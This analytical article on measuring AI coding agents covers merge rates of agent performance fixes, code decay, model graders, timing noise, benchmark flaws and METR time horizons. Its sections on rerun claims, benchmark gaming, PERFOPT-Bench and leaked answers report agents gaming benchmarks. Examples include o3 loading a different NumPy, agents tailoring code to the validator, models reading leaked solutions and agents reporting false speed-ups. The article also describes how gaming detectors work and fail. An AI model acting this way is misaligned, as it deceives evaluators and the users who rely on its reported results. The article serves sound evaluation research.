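The best predictor of acceptance was the share of earlier agent submissions that the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Acceptance also rose with the agent's own record in the project, from about a third when the project had never merged its work to 70% after 20 or more merges.

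Merged fixes also had a higher share of deletions, with a median of 26% of changed lines compared with 15% in rejected fixes. The difference held within individual agents and within projects that had both merged and rejected fixes. Maintainers may prefer patches that simplify code to patches that add another cache or helper, though the study can't show that this caused the decisions.

Qi and colleagues found no link between whether a fix was accepted and the kind of inefficiency it addressed or the presence of tests. They also found no benefit from measurements after controlling for which agent had submitted the fix.

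Many merges involved little or no review. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the agent works through its operator's account, and the operator made 81–95% of the merges. The owner of wavesurfer.js, which draws audio waveforms, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. But the code never set the variable it used to identify saved data, so it kept recalculating.

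Self-merging also complicates comparisons of quality between agents and people. In five projects that received many submissions from both, 41% of agent submissions and 80% of human ones were merged. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the figures are 39% and 35%. Much of the human advantage came from developers merging their own unapproved work.

#### Rerunning the claimed speed-ups

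To check whether the claims were true, Qi and colleagues drew 30 rejected fixes with a reported measurement and could run 23 of them. They ran each workload three times on the old code and three times on the new. They counted a claim as true if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, so a claimed twofold speed-up had to be at least 1.5 times.

Of the 23 claims, 6 held, 4 held partly and 13 did not hold, including 6 for fixes that made the code slower. One of these fixes was supposed to remove duplicate paths two to seven times as fast but took 2.5 times as long on 1,000 paths. Another, a cache for a Blender add-on, made a benchmark 57 times slower. The agent that wrote the cache had profiled the same version of the code for both the "before" and the "after" figures.

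A Claude Opus agent carried out these runs and had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. Some of the failed claims might therefore hold on the workloads the original agents targeted. The results still suggest that maintainers who rejected these fixes without comment rarely lost much.

Qi and colleagues also ran a more thorough test of 30 merged fixes, with 12 runs of each version at three workload sizes. Of these fixes, 18 delivered a real gain that matched any figure claimed for them, 3 fell short of the claimed figure, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. Comparing 18 of 30 with 6 of 23 does not show that maintainers can spot the good fixes, because the two samples and the rules for success were too different.

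Of the 30 merged fixes, 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. After one fix, a rate limiter let blocked users back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another fix replaced a simple search with a faster one that needs sorted data, and the new search missed an entry when the data arrived in descending order. None of the fixes' own tests covered the inputs that caused these changes.

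The tests were also poor evidence of speed. They could run on the old code for 28 of the fixes, and for 17 of those they passed there too, so they could not have shown whether the fix worked. Running the tests on the old code is easy to automate and worth doing for any patch that comes with its own tests.

Agents are also less likely than people to say that they checked their work. Qi and colleagues cite a finding by Peng and colleagues that 45.7% of agents' performance-related code changes reported some validation, compared with 63.6% of humans' changes. These figures count only the validation mentioned in the descriptions of the changes, and the Blender case shows that a reported measurement can be worthless.

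### Code that has to be extended

A reviewer can only guess whether a patch will make later work harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents build on their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The tool must later support JavaScript and C++, then search by the structure of the code, then fix what it finds, and finally support three more languages. An agent that designs the first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it.

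The agent starts each checkpoint with its earlier code but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes the program's external behavior and leaves the design open. The tests are hidden, and to fully solve a checkpoint the agent must pass its new tests and all tests from earlier checkpoints.

#### Measuring decay

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

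mass = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 30 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 30 × √100 = 300, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The total mass is 500, so erosion is 300/500, or 0.6.

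In the original experiments with 15 models, no agent fully solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, fully solving 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity rose during about as many. One agent's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of branches.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects written mostly by people. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded. It also got worse faster, though a checkpoint and a sampled commit don't represent the same amount of work. Small new programs and mature libraries also differ in ways unrelated to skill.

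The table combines that human average with selected results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard that now includes models from autumn 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
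| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Human projects, average | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's and less verbose than the average human project, but at medium effort it is still more verbose than the human average. Erosion has not improved in the same way. The best solve rate has risen by only three checkpoints out of 196, which could easily be chance. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at higher effort made its code much tidier and cost four times as much, but didn't help it solve more checkpoints.

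The low solve rates partly reflect strict scoring, since one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting passed all the new tests at 31.6% of checkpoints and the core tests at 69.4%. No human engineers attempted the problems, so we don't know how much of the remaining shortfall reflects a gap between agents and expert engineers.

#### Does tidier code help?

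Orlanski and colleagues also told agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code. With GPT-5.5, this cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out better, but in most cases it still got worse with each checkpoint.

The share of checkpoints the agent solved then fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, when it should have risen if tidier code were easier for the agent to extend. Perhaps the instruction distracted the agent from the requirements, or perhaps erosion and verbosity don't capture what makes code hard to extend. An agent could reduce erosion to zero by splitting a long function into arbitrary pieces, which wouldn't make the code any better. I'd therefore treat both measures as warning signs, and the later solve rate as the better test of a design.

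### Human reviewers, written criteria and model graders

Maintainers can notice problems that nobody anticipated, but they have to read every new patch. Writing criteria in advance moves most of that work to the start. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, more than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require for 150 tasks in 36 projects they maintain. A patch that fails a "blocker" scores zero, a harsher rule than the capped scores in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Other criteria, such as readability, affect the score only if the patch passes the blockers.

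Lu and colleagues automate much of this assessment. They run an agent's tests on the old code, where meaningful tests should fail. To catch unrelated changes, they limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. They check formatting with ordinary commands. If a good solution uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit. A model also grades qualities such as readability against the maintainer's instructions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later revision that still combines hidden tests with maintainers' criteria.

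In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These scores are weighted and don't measure the share of patches that a maintainer would accept.

#### Cost

Each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks took its maintainer more than 40 hours, or over 6,000 hours in total. If reviewing a patch by hand takes 20 minutes, five attempts at each task would produce 750 patches and take 250 hours to review. The written criteria would therefore save time only after about 24 models, or sooner if each model runs at several effort settings. Human review takes less time for a single comparison of two agents, but a leaderboard that tests every new release needs criteria it can reuse.

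#### Consistency

Unlike fixed tests, human and model graders may judge the same work differently each time. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes how Snorkel AI replaced a single model grader with a panel of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and averaged their scores. The panel's scores were more consistent when it regraded the same patch, and around 4% lower on average than the single grader's.

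Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, well ahead of the other models. When its patches also had to avoid unnecessary code and fit the codebase, its score fell to 34.7%, level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. About 44% of its patches that passed the tests fell short on quality. This resembles METR's result for older models, but without grades for human patches, we can't tell how strict the grading panel is.

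Graders can give consistent scores that are wrong. Lu and colleagues check for this with control patches like those in ExpertCrowd-SWE, and each task's author also writes four solutions that should earn different scores. These controls would be just as useful for checking a model that grades on its own.

#### Bias

Human reviewers may be biased against agents, which is a reason not to tell them who wrote each patch. Model graders may give higher scores to patches written by models from their own company or model family. The Senior SWE-Bench panel balances graders from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could still favour both companies' models over the open models on the same leaderboard. Adding a grader from a third company would help to test this.

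Model graders may also have seen the answer. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of performance fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project. With the outcomes hidden, the model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. This result is impressive but perhaps suspiciously good, because the maintainers' decisions seemed to depend little on the fixes themselves. Some merged fixes may already have included changes that reviewers requested, and the model might have seen the public discussions in training.

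A sensible compromise is for a model to grade every patch and for maintainers to blindly review a random sample of perhaps 100, including human patches. The evaluator can report how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects patches, separately for each maker's agents. If the model accepts 20% of bad patches and 90% of good ones, an acceptance rate of 50% means that about 43% of the patches are good, by the same correction as for human reviewers. If the error rates differ between makers, a single correction won't be enough, and evaluators should base the ranking on human decisions.

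## Testing whether a measured gap is real

An agent can score lower than an expert because of faults in the measurement, so evaluators should audit the measurement before drawing conclusions about the model. Some faults make agents look worse than they are, and others make them look better. One benchmark can have both kinds, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

| Fault | Agent's score | Symptom | Check |
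|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject valid solutions | Too low | Different agents fail the same test, often over a missing name | Have engineers read the failed patches |
| The request omits a requirement | Too low | Agents build sensible but different things | Trace each tested behaviour to the request or the code |
| Weak harness | Too low | The record is full of tool errors and failed edits | Rerun some tasks in a second harness |
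| Small budget | Too low | Runs hit the limit while the code is still improving | Double the budget on a sample |
| Contamination | Too high | The agent uses names it had no way to know | Compare with tasks newer than the model's training data |
| Solution left in the environment | Too high | The agent reads later commits or searches the web | Delete later history and block the network |
| Weak tests | Too high | Reviewers find passing patches incomplete | Submit patches with known faults |
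| Benchmark gaming | Too high | Some speed-ups are implausibly large | Time the patch on new inputs and read it |
| Timing noise | Either | Identical code gets different scores | Time the original code against itself |
| Too few tasks | Either | Dropping one task changes the ranking | Resample the tasks |

The control patches used in ExpertCrowd-SWE catch several of these faults with little effort, and they can also check speed measurements. The expert's own patch should get a speed-up ratio close to 1.0, and an empty patch should get a speed-up close to 1.0 and no credit.

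### Timing noise

A program's running time varies slightly between runs, because other programs compete for the processor and the data the program needs may or may not already be in fast memory. Suppose a workload takes 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds between runs, and an agent's patch reduces the average by 0.2 seconds. An evaluator who times each version once will measure the patched version as slower about a third of the time.

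Repeated runs reduce this problem. If *s* is the standard deviation and the evaluator times each version *n* times, the smallest saving that a standard 5% significance test will detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With ten runs of each version, the smallest detectable difference is 0.38 seconds, or about 4% of the running time. Detecting the real saving of 0.2 seconds would take about 36 runs of each. With fewer than ten runs, the formula somewhat underestimates the smallest detectable difference.

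More runs don't help if the two versions ran under different conditions. A program's first run is often slow because it has to load files from disk. If the old code runs first and takes 14 seconds from a cold start, and the new code then takes 10, a patch that changes nothing seems to make the program 1.4 times as fast. The usual remedy is to discard a few warm-up runs, keep both versions on the same otherwise idle machine, and alternate between them. But if users start the program afresh each time, as with many command-line tools, cold-start time is the right measure.

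#### How SWE-Opt separates gains from noise

SWE-Opt, Sarıkayak and colleagues' benchmark of 102 expert optimisations, has an unusually careful timing procedure. It came out in June 2026 under its original name, SWE-Pro, but is unrelated to SWE-Bench Pro, which tests bug fixes and new features rather than speed.

The harness first calls the function until its last four running times vary by less than 8%, or until it has made 12 warm-up calls. It then takes 5 to 12 samples, each the median of at least five calls, and normally stops once the 90% confidence interval is narrower than 10% of the mean. It repeats the process in fresh containers because memory layout can differ between them. A change counts only if it is at least twice as large as the widest confidence interval. If that interval spans 3% of the running time, a 6% gain counts, but if it spans 10%, the gain must be at least 20%. A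 real improvement that a company with large computing bills would want can therefore be reported as "no detectable gain".

The experts' patches made the code detectably faster on 93.1% of tasks. Working as agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so on 14.7% of tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash on 17.6%. At least 84% of each model's patches were correct, so most were correct but made no measurable difference to speed. The prompt also asked for lower memory use. The experts detectably changed peak memory on 70.6% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two tasks, and the other two models on none.

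The average speed-ups give a very different impression, with 25.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.5 for the experts. But an average over successes means little without the number of successes, and these averages include only tasks with a detectable change, about 15 for the model and 95 for the experts. A few extreme cases also account for most of the model's average.

The inputs also vary within each task, with a median of six combinations of data size, data type and settings. In one task from xarray, a library for labelled arrays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed a repeated step from a calculation over moving windows. The gain grew with the size of the data, reaching about a hundredfold on the largest input. A benchmark with a single small input would have missed most of this gain.

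Sarıkayak and colleagues ran everything on a MacBook. They tied each container to one processor core, but containers on a Mac run inside a virtual machine, so the operating system may still have moved the work between fast and slow cores. I expect the large gaps to hold on a server, but not every small one.

### Rerunning the experts' patches

An agent's failure to match an expert's patch is weak evidence of a capability gap if the patch isn't reliably faster than the original code. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the expert patches for all 740 tasks in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They reran each patch 12 times, with three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had Intel and AMD processors from different generations.

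| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Expert patch faster than the original in all 12 reruns | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Task meets the benchmark's own entry rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Typical variation between reruns, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf had the steadiest timings of the three benchmarks, but the typical expert patch hardly changes the measured runtime, probably because the benchmark times ordinary unit tests that barely use the improved code. A gap measured on SWE-Perf is therefore weak evidence about agents.

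The figure of 39 for GSO looks worse than it is. GSO's entry rule generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on every performance test, and Chen and colleagues counted a task as valid only if it met the rule all 12 times. A task that meets the rule 92% of the time has only a 37% chance of meeting it in all 12 independent reruns. However, four GSO tasks failed to run properly on at least one type of machine, for reasons such as missing external data or a processor instruction that some chips lack.

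These results are compatible with the earlier finding that switching machines did not change how often agents matched the expert on GSO. That finding came from timing the agent's patch and the expert's on the same machine, while Chen and colleagues tested whether the expert's gain over the original code was large enough on every machine.

#### Why two leaderboards disagree

Eight models, all run in the OpenHands harness, appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards by April 2026. The two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models in opposite orders. The last column of the table shows the SWE-fficiency ranking after Chen and colleagues limited how much one bad task could lower the score.

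| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Five of the nine disagreements involve GPT-5. Some of the others are close to ties. On GSO, for example, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by one task.

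The scoring rules explain much of the rest. GSO counts expert-level successes, while SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the worst results. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of a model's score. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5's speed-up was only 0.00134 times the expert's. That task alone accounted for a third of the weight in the model's overall score, which would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34 without it.

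When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the disagreements fell from nine to six. When they kept the harmonic mean but treated every ratio below 0.5 as 0.5, the new ranking disagreed with GSO's on only three pairs. A few very low ratios therefore seem to explain more of the disagreement than any broad difference in what the two benchmarks measure. The limit isn't necessarily a better rule, because it gives a patch a hundred times slower than the expert's the same score as one twice as slow. Very slow patches matter most to someone who deploys patches without checking them, since anyone who times each patch first can discard the slow ones.

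Chen and colleagues also took the best of ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed the rerun test. At least one submission matched the expert on 384 of them. No single agent did that well, and choosing the fastest of ten after the fact favours lucky timings. Still, only 66 tasks remain on which no submission matched the expert, so it may soon be hard to distinguish the strongest agents using these benchmarks.

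### Benchmark gaming

A patch can speed up the measured case without improving the program. It can store the answers to the test's inputs, skip work the tests don't check, or interfere with the timing.

In one GSO task, a library fetches rows of a dataset by position, which is much faster when the positions are consecutive. The expert's patch checks every position before using the faster method, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checked only the first, middle and last. Given the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, its code would return row 3 instead of row 7. The tests contained no such list. This could be called gaming or carelessness, but the speed-up isn't genuine either way. OpenAI's o3 was more clearly gaming the benchmark on a NumPy task. It added a start-up file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

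#### What screening found on GSO

Two of GSO's maintainers, Shetty and Jain (2025), built a detector for such patches. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a written definition of gaming, asks for a verdict several times, and takes the majority. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's attempts. Of all attempts, 18% were flagged even though they had passed the correctness tests.

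The effect on scores is smaller because crude tricks seldom reach 95% of the expert's speed. At that threshold, flagged patches made up 1–5% of attempts. Most models succeeded on fewer than one task in ten, so even this small share affected the rankings, and o3 fell from second place to sixth. For GPT-5.1 in the PerfAgent harness, screening removed five of its 45 successes, lowering its GSO score from 44.1% to 39.2%.

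Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the patches it had flagged. Those checks show how often it flags a patch wrongly, but not how many cases it misses. To measure the misses, someone would have to read a random sample of the patches it cleared. Repeated votes don't solve this, since they all come from the same model and probably miss the same cases.

Hidden tests can help catch cheating but may not be enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching agents that cheat on programming puzzles. A language-model judge did very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are probably more useful in speed benchmarks, where new inputs can expose stored answers. As Deng and colleagues note, SWE-fficiency has no hidden tests, so very large speed-ups there deserve more suspicion than on GSO.

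#### PERFOPT-Bench

PERFOPT-Bench combines hidden correctness tests, verified speed-ups and an audit of the causes of suspicious results. Cui and colleagues gave seven combinations of model and harness 12 correct but deliberately slow programs to speed up. An automated screen checked each run for possible shortcuts, and the researchers then examined the code, the timing logs and the agent's record. Experts decided the borderline cases.

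In the first round, a few speed-ups were far larger than any that passed the audit. In one case, the agent studied how the validator ran the program and then rewrote the code to suit those conditions. On a task about solving sparse systems of equations, agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 independently found the same way to produce the expected answers without solving the general problem. Cui and colleagues saw shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, but they examined too few runs to estimate a rate for each model.

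Whether an optimization is gaming or good engineering depends on what the code is for. A company that always processes the same kind of data may want code that is fast only on that kind. Cui and colleagues suggest replacing the test inputs with equivalent ones and checking that most of the gain remains. The task description should also specify whether the code has to work well on other inputs, so the agent knows which problem it is solving.

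When the audit rejected a result in PERFOPT-Bench, the researchers tightened the task and reran the agent. This removes false speed-ups, but it gives an agent that cheated a second chance while the others keep their first result. Reporting the first run as a failure alongside the rerun would be fairer. PERFOPT-Bench also compares agents with the slow starting code instead of an expert's patch, so its scores don't measure the gap between agents and experts.

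### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of agents' ability to fix real bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

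- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the request didn't mention. One request described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%. By late 2026 the best model was resolving nearly nine in ten tasks, so it must have passed some with faulty tests.

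Contamination is one likely explanation for why GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, had introduced it around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much of them. Each of the three models questioned could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the request for some tasks.

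This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Comparing their success on older and newer tasks of similar difficulty would give a better estimate. FormulaCode made a similar comparison for speed and found no consistent drop on newer tasks, so contamination may matter less there than on SWE-bench Verified.

#### The replacement had the same problems

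OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI built the benchmark, whose public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

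An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Neither group looked closely at the other 445 tasks, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers said the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let incomplete work pass, while the investigation with agents put this at 4.1%. The remaining faults, which mostly lower scores, affect 23–25% of tasks. This is close to the upper end of the range in a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable as written.

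Agents could also look up some answers. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. The SWE-Bench Pro containers held each project's full history, including the solution, and Datacurve found Claude models reading it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding copied solutions. This problem is easier to fix than contamination in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs in which agents had no network access and all project history after the original bug report was deleted.

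I think an evaluator with a limited budget should start with the tasks that every strong agent fails and the ones that agents pass suspiciously easily. Reading 20 of each will often show whether the tests are the problem. But correcting only the unfair failures would bias the score upwards, so the evaluator should check successes just as carefully.

### Too few tasks

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks eight times each. It solves three tasks every time, three tasks never, and the other four 7, 4, 2 and 1 times. That makes 38 successes in 80 attempts, or 47.5%.

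If these were 80 independent attempts at different tasks, the 95% interval would be about 11 points either way. But the runs show only how the agent does on these ten tasks. With *T* tasks and *R* runs of each, the standard error of the score is

√(*B*/*T* + *W*/(*T* × *R*))

where *B* is the variance in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. In this example, the interval is about 28 points either way with eight runs per task and still about 27 with eighty.

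#### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks, and it works for almost any scoring rule:

1. Average the runs for each task, so that each task has one result.
2. Draw tasks at random until the new set is as large as the original. The same task can appear more than once, and some won't appear at all.
3. Calculate the overall score for this new set.
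4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

For the ten tasks above, the interval runs from roughly 20% to 75%. With so few tasks, even this is somewhat too narrow.

Two agents can be compared by repeatedly drawing a sample of tasks, using the same sample for both, and calculating the difference in their success rates each time. In Shetty and colleagues' GSO results, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 45 of the 102 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 41. If both models succeeded on 30 of the same tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.7's lead would run from about −6 to +14 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with either model being better. The results for each task are public, so anyone can replace the assumed 30 with the actual number.

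The bootstrap also shows that a single task can change a harmonic mean substantially, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.225 on SWE-fficiency is much less precise than three decimal places suggest. About 37% of resampled versions of the benchmark would leave out the model's worst task, which would raise the score to around 0.34. About 26% would include that task at least twice, which would lower the score to around 0.17 or less.

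On PERFOPT-Bench, the ranking of two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.7 depends on one task. The model's geometric mean speed-up is 7.4 in OpenCode and 6.7 in Claude Code. On the text-processing task, the speed-ups are 23.5 and 1.04. Without that task, the means become 6.7 and 7.9, putting Claude Code ahead. Each combination of model and harness ran only once per task, so the 1.04 may have come from an unlucky run.

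Resampling assumes that the tasks are independent examples of the work the evaluator cares about. Tasks from the same project are often similarly difficult, and 70 of GSO's 102 tasks come from NumPy and pandas. An evaluator drawing conclusions about other projects should resample whole projects, which usually gives a wider interval. Resampling cannot show how an agent would do on kinds of work the benchmark leaves out.

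### A checklist for reading a published gap

1. Which model, harness, budget and benchmark version produced the score, and when?
2. Who or what was the expert, and did the expert have information or time that the agent lacked?
3. Does the expert's patch get full credit from the same grader, and does an empty patch get none?
4. Did someone read a sample of both the failed and the successful patches?
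5. Could the agent have seen the solution in training, in the project's history or online?
6. For a speed-up, how many times did the evaluator run each version, on what machines, and how small a gain could they detect?
7. How many tasks and projects are there, and does the interval account for the choice of tasks?
8. Does the conclusion survive a different reasonable scoring rule, or the removal of the most extreme task?

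## Measuring in human working time and comparing model generations

Even a sound score stops being useful once every strong model passes nearly every task. SWE-bench Verified has almost reached that point, so a better model has little room to improve its score. A harder benchmark leaves more room, but its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because nobody can convert 40% on one benchmark into a percentage on another.

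Human working time gives a longer scale that covers both ten-minute and twenty-hour tasks. As models improve, evaluators can add longer tasks without changing the unit.

### From timed engineers to a time horizon

METR described its method in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and has since expanded the set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours.

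METR pays skilled people to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which for *n* times is the *n*th root of their product. If two engineers finish in 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and one very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

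For each model, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness, then does six independent runs of every task in the main set. Reviewers check runs that may have involved cheating and rescore them where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR weights each task by 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

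#### A worked example

If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* the length of a task and *β* the steepness of the curve, then

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by exp(*β*), which is about 1.8 when *β* is 0.6.

Suppose agent A has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a *β* of 0.6. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so *β*(log₂ 8 − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.31 doublings below 8 hours, at about 1.6 hours.

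The table compares A with agent B, which has the same *β* and a horizon of 16 hours.

| Task length | A succeeds | B succeeds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 97% | 2 |
| 1 hour | 86% | 92% | 6 |
| 4 hours | 65% | 77% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 16 hours | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| 32 hours | 23% | 35% | 12 |

Model B can handle tasks twice as long as model A can, but a benchmark of 100 fifteen-minute tasks would hardly show it, because the 2-point difference between their scores is smaller than its standard error. With 100 eight-hour tasks, the difference would be about twice its standard error.

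The 50% horizon is a poor guide for someone who needs dependable work. Agent A's 99% horizon would be only about 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If A had the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve, with a *β* of 1.0, its 80% horizon would be 3.1 hours instead of 1.6. Published values of *β* are directly comparable only if their formulas use the same logarithm. With natural logarithms, A's *β* would be 0.87.

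#### Doubling times and yearly growth

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. METR's original estimate of seven months means slightly more than threefold annual growth, and its latest estimate of 3.6 months means about tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision of the suite, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, with a slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no sign of one yet.

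If *β* stays at 0.6, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 2.31 doublings. At this pace, the 80% horizon will take about eight months to reach today's 50% horizon.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated by the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

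For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That description is generous, because 27 hours is just over three eight-hour days, and a 50% horizon means that half the attempts fail at that length. With a *β* of 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 5.4 hours.

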